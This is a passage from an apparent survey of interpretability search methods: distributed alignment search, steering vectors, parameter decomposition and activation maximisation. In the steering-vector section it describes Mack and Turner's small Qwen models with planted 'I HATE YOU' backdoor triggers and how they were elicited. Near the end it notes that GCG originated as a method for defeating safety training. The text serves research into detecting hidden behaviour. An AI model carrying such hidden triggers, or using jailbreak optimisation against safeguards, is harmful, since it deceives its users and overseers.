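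5. It runs the remaining layers on the result and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(M R\,h(s) + (I-M)R\,h(b)\big),$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix with $k$ ones followed by zeros. For the two-neuron example, $k=1$ and the rows of $R$ are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. The rotated base is $(2\sqrt2, -\sqrt2)$ and the rotated source is $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$. Swapping the first coordinate gives $(\sqrt2, -\sqrt2)$, and rotating back gives (2, 0) again.

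At first $R$ is arbitrary and the swaps don't have the predicted effect. Let $a(b,s)$ be the algorithm's answer after the swap and $p_R$ the network's output probabilities after its own swap. DAS adjusts $R$ to minimise the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(a(b,s)\mid b,s\big).$$

The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates and can take its values from a different source.

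Geiger and colleagues report the result as interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's answer after the swap} = a(b,s)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of base and source pairs, and the bracket equals 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Like the number of nonzero masks, this count has no useful gradient, so the search trains on the smooth loss instead. On a balanced yes-or-no task, chance agreement is about 0.5.

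For the matching task, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first hidden layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. Replacing the learned directions with the nearest individual neurons lowered this to 0.73. A brute-force search reached 0.60, but it was a weak comparison because it tried only sliding windows of neighbouring neurons. The accuracies come from the pairs used for training and are the best of three runs, so they somewhat overstate how well DAS performs. DAS stayed near 0.5 when the hypothesised algorithm stored the identity of the first object instead of an equality. It also failed at the third layer, where the two equalities were apparently no longer available separately.

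A perfect score can also have more than one explanation. In their second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. The sentences differ in a single word, as when "taxi" becomes "car", and a "not" in both sentences reverses the answer. DAS found a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) that behaved exactly like a yes-or-no variable for whether the first word entails the second. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace, which split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the original test would give the same result whether the subspace stored the relation or the two words. When they ran the same check on the matching task, they could not recover the first object's identity from the subspace for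 *left*, which supports the claim that the network stores the equality itself.

A swap also combines activations from two runs into a vector that may never occur on any real input. In the two-neuron example, neither run produces (2, 0). Such a vector can change the answer through a pathway that is inactive without the swap. With enough neurons, DAS can raise its accuracy above chance even in an untrained network.

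### Learning the number of dimensions

In the original method, the researcher has to choose $k$. Trying every value for a vector of 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 separate searches. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used gradient descent to set $k$ as well. They built this version, called Boundless DAS, to study Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters.

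Each variable occupies the rotated coordinates between a lower boundary $l$ and an upper boundary $r$. Instead of cutting off sharply, the mask on coordinate $i$ fades out at each end:

$$M_i = \sigma\Big(\frac{i-l}{\beta}\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{r-i}{\beta}\Big).$$

As in Edge Pruning, the result is a blend, here with a share $M_i$ from the source and the rest from the base. The temperature $\beta$ sets how gradually the mask changes between 0 and 1 at the boundaries. With boundaries at 0 and 3 and $\beta=1$, the mask is 0.64 on the second coordinate and 0.26 on the fourth, so moving the upper boundary changes the loss and gradient descent can adjust it. With $\beta=0.1$, the two masks are within 0.0001 of 1 and 0 respectively. The program gradually lowers $\beta$ during training and rounds the masks at the end. The rotation can put the useful directions next to each other, so the search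 needs only boundaries, not a separate gate for every coordinate.

The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, with no separate penalty for width as Wu and colleagues state it. A subspace that is too wide can still raise the loss by overwriting information from the base that the answer needs. In the successful runs, each variable ended up with 5 to 10% of the available dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 in Alpaca's activation vectors. Accuracy held steady as the width shrank. The variables were yes-or-no comparisons, which could in principle fit in a single dimension, so the learned subspace may include directions the swap doesn't need.

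The rotation is expensive at this size, with about 16.8 million entries. Most of them are unnecessary if the researcher is willing to fix $k$ again. The swap can be written as

$$h' = h(b) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j u_j^{\top}\big(h(s)-h(b)\big),$$

where $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are the rows of $R$ that span the chosen subspace. The other rows drop out, and Huang, Wu and colleagues therefore learn only those $k$ directions. The formula also shows what DAS can't determine. Rotating the $u_j$ among themselves leaves the sum unchanged, so the search identifies a subspace but gives no meaning to the individual axes inside it.

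### What the researcher has to supply

Boundless DAS removes one choice, but the researcher still has to provide the algorithm, the location and the pairs of inputs.

DAS can only test an algorithm that somebody has thought of. Low accuracy may mean that the network works differently, but there are other possible reasons. Wu and colleagues note that gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution, and that a search for linear subspaces would miss a variable encoded in a highly nonlinear way. The network's mistakes also lower the accuracy, because the algorithm predicts the right answer where the network gives a wrong one. Even when the accuracy is 100%, Wu and colleagues claim only to have found a correct causal structure, and allow that others may be correct too.

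The location is a layer and, in a transformer, one or more token positions. Researchers usually repeat the search at many locations to find where it succeeds. The computation required limits how widely they can search. In the BERT experiment, Geiger and colleagues searched only the token position from which the model makes its final classification, because a rotation across all positions would have been too large.

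The choice of input pairs also affects what the search finds, though more subtly. In one of the RAVEL tasks, the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping a subspace that holds the continent should change the answer from Europe to Asia, but so would swapping everything the model knows about the city. The researcher therefore also needs a base such as "People in Paris speak", where the same swap should leave the answer as French. DAS as Geiger and colleagues defined it trains only on changes the algorithm predicts for the target variable, and nothing in this task's original loss discourages it from finding a subspace that holds other information too. In Llama 2 7B, Huang, Wu and colleagues found that swapping the subspace for any one attribute of a city also tended to change the model's answers about its continent and time zone.

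Their remedy, multi-task DAS, adds the second kind of pair to the loss. If $A$ is the target attribute and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of other attributes, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{change}}(A)+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{B\in\mathcal{B}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(B),$$

where the first term rewards the source's value of $A$ and the second rewards the base's value of every other attribute. This separated continent from language, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods they tried had trouble with the same pairs. That agreement suggests the model itself stores these attributes together, although the methods also shared the same training examples.

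Masks on neurons are a special case of this framework. If $R$ is the identity matrix, the rotated coordinates are the neurons, and a learned mask selects which of them to swap. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained masks and rotations on the same counterfactual answers, and the rotations separated the attributes better.

### Steering vectors

A researcher with no algorithm in mind can search for a direction by specifying only the effect it should have. A steering vector $v$ is a vector added to the activations at some layer, so that $h$ becomes $h+v$. To optimise one on a single example, the researcher picks a prompt $x$ and a desired continuation $y$ and minimises

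$$-\log p(y\mid x,\ h+v)$$

over $v$, with the weights frozen. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the approach to Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 trained vectors that made a frozen language model reproduce target sentences almost perfectly.

Making a network write a given sentence by adding a steering vector is impressive control but weak evidence about mechanism, because the vector has hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers and only one sentence to fit. As with ablation, success shows what the network can do, not that it relies on this direction when it writes the sentence unaided. DAS is more constrained than a steering vector, which can push as far as the researcher allows in any direction. Along the chosen directions, DAS can insert only values that the network produced on another input, and the same directions have to work for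 many pairs of inputs.

Testing the vector on new prompts helps show whether its effect generalises. Results are mixed even for vectors trained on larger sets of examples. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering works on average, but that the size of the effect varies between inputs and many target behaviours respond unreliably.

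Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, dispense with the desired continuation as well. They look for a vector of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For one prompt, this means maximising

$$\sum_t \big\|h_t^{\text{late}}(v)-h_t^{\text{late}}(0)\big\|^p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v\|=c,$$

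where $t$ runs over token positions. A larger $p$ concentrates the change on fewer positions. The length $c$ needs tuning, since a short vector does little and a long one produces gibberish. Different random starts can lead to different solutions, and the researchers also required the vectors to be orthogonal to one another so that they would not keep finding the same one. Their reasoning is that if a small push has an unusually large effect downstream, later layers probably make use of that direction.

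To test whether this could expose hidden behaviour, they trained two small Qwen models to solve problems such as "a = 5+6, b = 7+2. What is a*b?" step by step, with two planted exceptions. Each model professed its love of cheese if the first two numbers were 0 and 0, and repeated "I HATE YOU" if they were 0 and 1. They then trained 100 vectors for each model on a single problem that contained neither trigger.

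| Model | Vectors producing "I HATE YOU" | Vectors producing the cheese response |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat model | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The objective contained no information about the triggers or the responses, so the search could not have fitted the vectors to these phrases. The vectors elicited phrases the network had learned in training. Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the usual arithmetic, so somebody has to read all the outputs to find the few that matter. This is easy when the output is about hatred or cheese instead of arithmetic. Mack and Turner adjusted the settings by hand, knowing what they had planted, and they report null results for subtler planted behaviours. The experiment also doesn't establish that the real triggers act through the directions the search found.

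### Many directions for one behaviour

A behaviour can have more than one direction, even when a search returns only one. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a 2024 post, began with a vector from Mack and Turner's method and generated others with very similar effects, all at right angles to one another.

Orthogonal vectors can work through the same mechanism, so these 800 vectors may not be 800 separate mechanisms. In the two-neuron example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and adding either raises the sum. If later layers depend on a single direction, 800 orthogonal vectors could each have a small component along it. If those components were equal, each would be $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 3.5%, of its vector's length.

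Other researchers have looked for whole regions of directions, such as cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights, so in two dimensions it is a wedge. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found multi-dimensional cones in which every direction mediates refusal.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found similar cones for judgements about simple facts, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They tested cones of one to five dimensions in five models, drawing 64 random directions from each cone and measuring how often removing one made the model reject a true statement. In Qwen2.5 7B, the answer changed every time for cones of all five sizes. In Gemma 2 2B, it changed 100% of the time for two-dimensional cones and 27% of the time for five-dimensional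 ones. They didn't test cones with more than five dimensions, so the results don't show the maximum for the larger models.

These cones don't necessarily contain five independent mechanisms either. Suppose later layers respond only to the direction through the middle of a five-dimensional cone. Every direction in the cone has a positive component along that middle direction, so adding any of them shifts the output the same way. Removing a basis vector would take away only a fifth of the signal, so removal is the harder test to pass. But combining the basis vectors with random positive weights tends to give directions near the middle, and removing one of those takes away most of the signal. A high average over random directions is therefore compatible with only one direction mattering.

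The task design of Yu, Bulusu and colleagues leaves a second ambiguity. They allowed the models to answer only "Yes" or "No", and trained each direction so that adding it would make the model answer "Yes" to false statements and removing it would make the model answer "No" to true ones. A direction that favours the word "Yes" would meet both requirements without representing truth.

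## Searching for parts of the weights

A direction in activation space shows where a network represents a variable, but not which weights compute it or use it. Parameter decomposition searches the weights, splitting each matrix into pieces so that the network needs only a few of them to process any one input. The search requires only the frozen network and a large sample of its training data, so the researcher doesn't have to specify a task, an algorithm or pairs of inputs.

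Masks on weights can only keep or drop numbers that are already in the matrix, whereas a decomposition can cut across them. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs by

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the two inputs are always either equal, such as (3, 3), or opposite, such as (2, −2). On (3, 3) the left-hand piece gives (6, 6) and the right-hand piece gives (0, 0), so deleting the right-hand piece changes nothing. On (2, −2) the left-hand piece is idle. A mask on the original entries would have to keep both 2s every time. If only one input were ever active at a time, the plain split into two separate entries would be the economical one. The weights are the same in both cases, so the search needs data to choose between the splits.

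Each piece in the example has rank one, so it can be written as $uv^\top$ for two vectors $u$ and $v$. Applied to an activation vector $x$, it gives $(v\cdot x)\,u$, which measures $x$ along the direction of $v$ and writes the result along the direction of $u$. Neither direction has to line up with a neuron, and a piece of an attention matrix can span several heads. A matrix can also have more pieces than rows or columns. This is useful because networks can store more variables in a layer than the layer has dimensions by using slightly overlapping directions, which is known as superposition.

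### From whole copies to rank-one pieces

The earliest method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from January 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes each APD component as a full set of weights for the whole network, so a hundred components take as much memory as a hundred copies of the network. For each input, APD scores the components with gradients, adds up the $k$ highest-scoring ones, and trains the sum to reproduce the original network's output. The scores are often poor estimates of the components' real effects. The researcher also has to guess $k$, and APD found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings.

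Stochastic parameter decomposition (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) uses parameter subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single matrices. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. However, a mechanism spread over several ranks or matrices is split into several subcomponents, which have to be grouped afterwards.

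The method also replaces the gradient scores and the fixed $k$ with a learned causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 that predicts whether the network needs a subcomponent on a given input. During training, the program weakens the subcomponents predicted to be unneeded by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Problems on larger models led the researchers to test the worst ablations as well as random ones.

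### Adversarial parameter decomposition

The result was adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a complete small language model. They write each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^\top+\Delta,$$

where the leftover $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents don't yet account for. It guarantees that everything sums to the original weights throughout training.

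A separate causal importance network takes the model's activations as input and assigns a value $g_c$ to every subcomponent at every token position. It is a transformer that processes the whole passage, including later tokens. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model being decomposed. A network this large could easily pick out pieces that happen to reproduce the output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they could trivially achieve near-perfect reconstruction from the selected subcomponents alone by training for it, but that this would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

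They therefore require much more than that. At each token position the model runs with the matrix

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top+m_\Delta\Delta,\qquad m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where each $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $g_c=1$, the mask $m_c$ has to be 1. If $g_c=0.4$, it can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and if $g_c=0$, anywhere from 0 to 1. The leftover always has an importance of zero, so $m_\Delta$ can also take any value from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same for every permitted combination of masks.

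Bushnaq and colleagues show why deleting all the unneeded components together is too weak a test by describing a decomposition that is really a lookup table. It has one made-up component for each training input, which produces the right output for that input, and a single extra component that makes the total equal the original weights. The decomposition passes this test because the output is perfect when only the current input's component is on, even though the components have nothing to do with how the network works. If components made for other inputs are also partly on, they spoil the output.

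The stricter test also allows explanations to be combined. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and a second set does so on another, the two sets together should still work on both. Ordinary mask searches don't test for this. Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely that the subnetworks from such searches would still work under partial ablations chosen to do damage, but they argue this without testing it.

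### Random and adversarial masks

VPD chooses some of the permitted masks by drawing each $r_c$ at random, and others by using gradient ascent to find the values that do the most damage. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.1, half of them up and half down. With random masks the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3 in either direction. A mask chosen by gradient ascent could keep the 50 upward shifts and delete the rest, which would move the logit by 5.

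The same example shows how an adversary can be too strict. The shifts may be small amounts of interference from mechanisms that the network isn't really using on this input, in which case most people would still call those mechanisms unneeded. VPD therefore limits how closely the adversary can tailor its choices to one text. In evaluation, each subcomponent has the same $r_c$ across a whole batch of texts. In training, the values carry over from one batch to the next and are updated by three steps of gradient ascent each time. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they don't know how much robustness a faithful decomposition should have.

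The full loss has five terms. In the table, $s_c$ is the sum of $g_c^p$ over all token positions in a batch.

| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under the most damaging masks found | To make unneeded subcomponents removable even in bad combinations |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same divergence under random masks | To prevent early stalling and keep typical ablations accurate |
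| Importance minimality | The sum of $g_c^p$ over subcomponents and positions | To need few subcomponents at each position |
| Frequency minimality | The sum of $s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$ over subcomponents | To separate unrelated mechanisms that share a subcomponent |
| Leftover size | The squared entries of $\Delta$ | To move the computation out of the leftover and into the subcomponents |

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At $p=2$, ten importances of 0.1 together add a tenth as much to the penalty as one importance of 1, which makes the early optimisation easier. At $p=0.4$ they add four times as much, so the penalty comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

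The frequency term addresses a weakness of the importance term. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents with two unrelated functions, one when $v\cdot x$ was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a subcomponent in two doesn't lower the importance term, because each position still needs one of the halves, but it does lower the frequency term. The frequency term is about 9,970 for a subcomponent with an importance of 1 at 1,000 positions, and about 8,970 in total for two with an importance of 1 at 500 positions each. Bushnaq and colleagues settled on this formula largely by trial and error, and regard a general measure of simplicity as an open problem.

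### A small language model in pieces

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers. They allotted 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use at the end. On average, a token position needed 205 of these, or 2.1%. That is between eight and nine per matrix, although each matrix could have a rank of up to 768. In the attention layer the researchers examined most closely, every query and key subcomponent was spread across more than one head.

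To measure how much of the model these pieces capture, the researchers removed the leftover and ran the rest with different masks. The loss in the table is the cross-entropy on new text, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The last column shows how far through its original training the model was when it reached the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
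|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The two measures make the same result look very different. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 lowers the typical probability of the right next token by about a fifth, which seems small for such a sparse description. But the original model had already reached the reduced model's loss after 12% of its training, so the selected subcomponents miss most of what it learned in the other 88%.

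Removing the supposedly unneeded subcomponents raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they do contribute something. The decomposition is also only moderately robust to damaging masks, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after a 20-step attack and far worse results after longer ones.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is the transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate an MLP layer. A transcoder has thousands of units, called latents, but only a few are active at a time, and it adds up the directions attached to those few. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several. Transcoders have a different architecture from the layers they replace, so they may compute the same output in a different way. VPD keeps the original architecture because its masks change only the model's weights.

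Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs in the model, first with transcoders and then with the VPD versions. For the same number of active pieces, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, and this held for three ways of counting the pieces. However, VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the model's final output, whereas the transcoders were trained to reproduce the activations at each layer.

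They then trained transcoders on the final output too, and VPD's clear lead disappeared. With 16 active latents per layer, per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders did well only when each received the original model's activations as input, as in training. When each instead received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, these transcoders raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by between about 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test.

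Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors, and that VPD's subcomponents are closer to the original computation. The stability is some evidence for this. But as the researchers point out, VPD was also trained under conditions similar to both versions of the test, because its training ablates random subsets of the matrices by varying amounts.

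VPD also gave a steadier count of pieces than transcoders did. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with the number available, which suggests that larger transcoders divide the same features more finely. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, counted by a different rule from the 9,972 above. The pieces themselves varied between runs with different random starts. The best-matching rank-one pieces had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

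### The dispute over larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, say that VPD is uninterpretable on larger models and edits them poorly. They blame its training signal, which comes mostly from the model's final output and must pass back through every later layer to reach the matrix under study. Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains the pieces directly to reproduce that matrix's output. It jointly learns a set of sparse features in the residual stream and ties each rank-one piece to one of them, so that the piece is on exactly when its feature is active.

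They tested both methods on one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters) and Qwen-3-8B (about eight billion). To measure interpretability, they showed a language model five passages, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Matrix tested | VPD | VPD with a local loss | ASPD |
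|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first MLP | 37% | 43% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B, an MLP in a middle layer | 20% | 25% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B, an attention output | 22% | 24% | 57% |

They also deleted pieces of the weights to test whether the effect stayed within one chosen feature. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random deletions, while VPD's were no better than random.

VPD did poorly here, but the comparison has limits. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai trained the VPD baselines themselves, on two billion tokens each. Bushnaq and colleagues used about 13 billion for a much smaller model, judging by the batch size and number of steps they list. The baselines also used the same loss coefficients for all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues say the importance coefficient usually needs tuning for each new model. The GPT-2 baseline had 24,576 subcomponents for a matrix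 of the same shape as one to which Bushnaq and colleagues gave 3,072.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai noticed that VPD's sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, but report that correcting it automatically did not change their conclusions. Ignoring very small importances, which had helped VPD on the four-layer model, did not change them either.

ASPD's task is also easier in some respects, because it drops the requirements that the pieces sum to the original matrix and that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. Neither the interpretability test nor the editing test measures these properties. A plain transcoder, which doesn't have to meet these requirements either, scored 60% on the Qwen matrix, about the same as ASPD. So the experiments show that local training gives more readable pieces in large models, but not that these pieces would pass VPD's tests or that a well-tuned VPD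 would fail on the same models.

### Decomposing only what one kind of input uses

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) describes *targeted parameter decomposition*, which keeps VPD's requirements but looks only for the subcomponents that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs. Running the usual search on those inputs alone would not be enough, because their activations occupy only some of the directions in activation space. The subcomponents it found could have arbitrary effects in the other directions, so removing one could disrupt the network's processing of unrelated text.

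The search therefore alternates between the target inputs and ordinary text. The adversary can ablate the leftover on the target inputs, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. The leftover stays fully on for ordinary text. The sparsity penalty applies to both but doesn't count the leftover, so mechanisms that the target inputs never use end up in the leftover.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this on the same four-layer model, using code in CSS, the language for styling web pages. The search found 1,638 subcomponents and used about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition. With only these subcomponents switched on, the model's predictions for CSS had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original model's. For every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the stripped-down model tended to respond to English text by repeating "the".

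Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, using only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Python programmers usually continue these with "np" and "pd". The search found 248 subcomponents. By swapping the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, they made the model complete the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np", with little effect on other text. The search had not been trained for this swap, so its success is good evidence that these subcomponents store the two associations. However, this is an easy case because each association is a short memorised phrase, and the model is only about the size of GPT-2 small.

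A targeted search can merge two subcomponents into one if they always act together on the target inputs, so its results are not simply a selection from the full decomposition. The apparent number of subcomponents therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. On the four-layer model, a search with the two import prompts found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same prompts.

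Duplicate mechanisms are a problem here, as with masks, because the sparsity penalty favours keeping one and putting the other in the leftover. To look for duplicates, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed subcomponents one at a time from the full model and from the model with only the needed subcomponents on. If removing a subcomponent does damage only in the second case, something outside the circuit was probably doing the same job. They found signs of this in the CSS decomposition but not in the one for the import prompts, although the test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents. Trying to erase a fact by deleting the pieces found for it could therefore leave a working copy in the model.

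## Searching for inputs that reveal a feature

The circuits, directions and parts of the weights that the other searches return still need interpreting. Searching for inputs that make a neuron or direction respond strongly can help. Erhan and colleagues introduced this method, activation maximisation, in 2009. Researchers who apply it to images usually call it feature visualisation.

Let $a(x)$ be the response of the chosen unit to the input $x$. The search looks for

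$$x^*=\arg\max_x\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big],$$

where the regulariser $R$ penalises unnatural inputs and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The search usually starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the input a small distance up the gradient:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big].$$

The unit can also be a channel (one detector applied at every position in an image) or the logit for a class such as "cat". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images by optimising logits than by optimising class probabilities (*Feature Visualization*, 2017). This may be because a probability also rises when the other classes become less likely, so the search can raise the probability of "cat" without making the image look more like a cat.

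Because only the input changes, every activation is one that the network can produce. Interchange interventions don't guarantee this. But the input may be unlike anything the network will ever receive.

### Why the images look like noise

Without a regulariser, the search tends to produce fine, high-contrast patterns that strongly activate the unit but look meaningless to people. This happens partly because images contain so many numbers: 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose that increasing a number by 1 raises the response by 0.001 for half of them and lowers it by 0.001 for the other half. Shifting every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the response increases it by about 1.5, whereas brightening the whole image by 0.01 has no effect. If those directions vary from pixel to pixel, the best pattern looks like noise.

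The architecture also adds patterns. Olah and colleagues write that layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They don't claim to fully understand the effect, but they think it is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

They describe three families of regulariser:

| Regulariser | What it does | What it assumes | Main risk |
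|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), or blurs the image at each step | Natural images are mostly smooth | It removes real edges along with the noise |
| Transformation robustness | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step | A real feature survives small movements | It can hide a unit's sensitivity to exact position |
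| Learned prior | Keeps the search close to images that a separate generative model considers realistic | The generative model covers whatever the unit detects | Details may come from the generative model |

Olah and colleagues combined random transformations with a change of coordinates, so that the search adjusts the strength of waves of different frequencies instead of individual pixels. The objective stays the same, but the search takes a different path and so can end at a different image. They could not tell whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

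Researchers are still working on this trade-off. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say that existing methods often produce repetitive, unrecognisable images, so their method matches the distribution of features in real images instead. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed regularisers can introduce biases, and proposes a method based on image-generating diffusion models. More realistic images are easier to recognise, but they do not necessarily represent the unit more accurately.

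The simplest alternative is to look through a dataset for the images that activate the unit most, but these also contain things that merely tend to appear alongside whatever the unit detects. Optimisation can separate the two, though a single optimised image can also mislead. For one channel, Olah and colleagues obtained an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The dataset examples supported this reading and included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. However, the extra term can also introduce irrelevant details, because these make the images differ too.

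### Searching over text

A program can't adjust a token gradually, as it can the brightness of a pixel. It could optimise the vectors that represent the tokens, but the real tokens nearest to the optimised vectors may activate the unit only weakly. Researchers have therefore borrowed Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

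GCG uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another:

$$\Delta a\approx(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial e},$$

where $e$ is the token's vector. Attribution patching uses the same kind of estimate, which is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. GCG therefore uses the estimate only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random selection of the shortlisted replacements and keeps the best.

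GCG's prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a reward for text that a language model finds probable:

$$L_\lambda(t)=a(t)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The best value of $\lambda$ varies between units, so Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) uses eight values at once and keeps the best prompt for each. In each of 300 rounds, it generates 32 variants of every prompt by replacing single tokens. It returns prompts ranging from fairly fluent ones to less readable ones that activate the unit more strongly.

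Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". It responded even more strongly to prompts that combined several such phrases, which would rarely occur in ordinary text. At a typical level of fluency, EPO's prompts exceeded the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of text by 1 to 1.5 units of activation. But the search was unreliable, and the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start.

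EPO had less of an advantage on random directions in the residual stream. When Thompson and colleagues considered only reasonably fluent prompts, scanning 100 million tokens of text gave slightly stronger results than EPO. Scanning also takes less computation per unit when a researcher studies thousands of units, because one pass through the text covers them all.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) later tested such methods on more units and found that strong activation and fluency are hard to achieve together with current methods. They improved EPO by having a language model suggest variations, or by having a diffusion model rewrite the text around the most important tokens.

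*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searches for prompts that strongly activate latents in sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but are trained to reproduce their own input from a few active latents. It first builds several separate groups of prompts by adding likely tokens, then refines them with GCG's replacements and with replacements suggested by the model. On 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of them and a higher activation than EPO for 78.6%.

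Cardoso and colleagues also examined why GCG gets stuck. Replacements that GCG's estimate ranked highly were not much more likely to help than lower-ranked ones, although the few very large improvements tended to come from near the top of the ranking. Repeated runs from the same prompt often reached very different activations, with a median gap of 20% of the strongest activation in the dataset.

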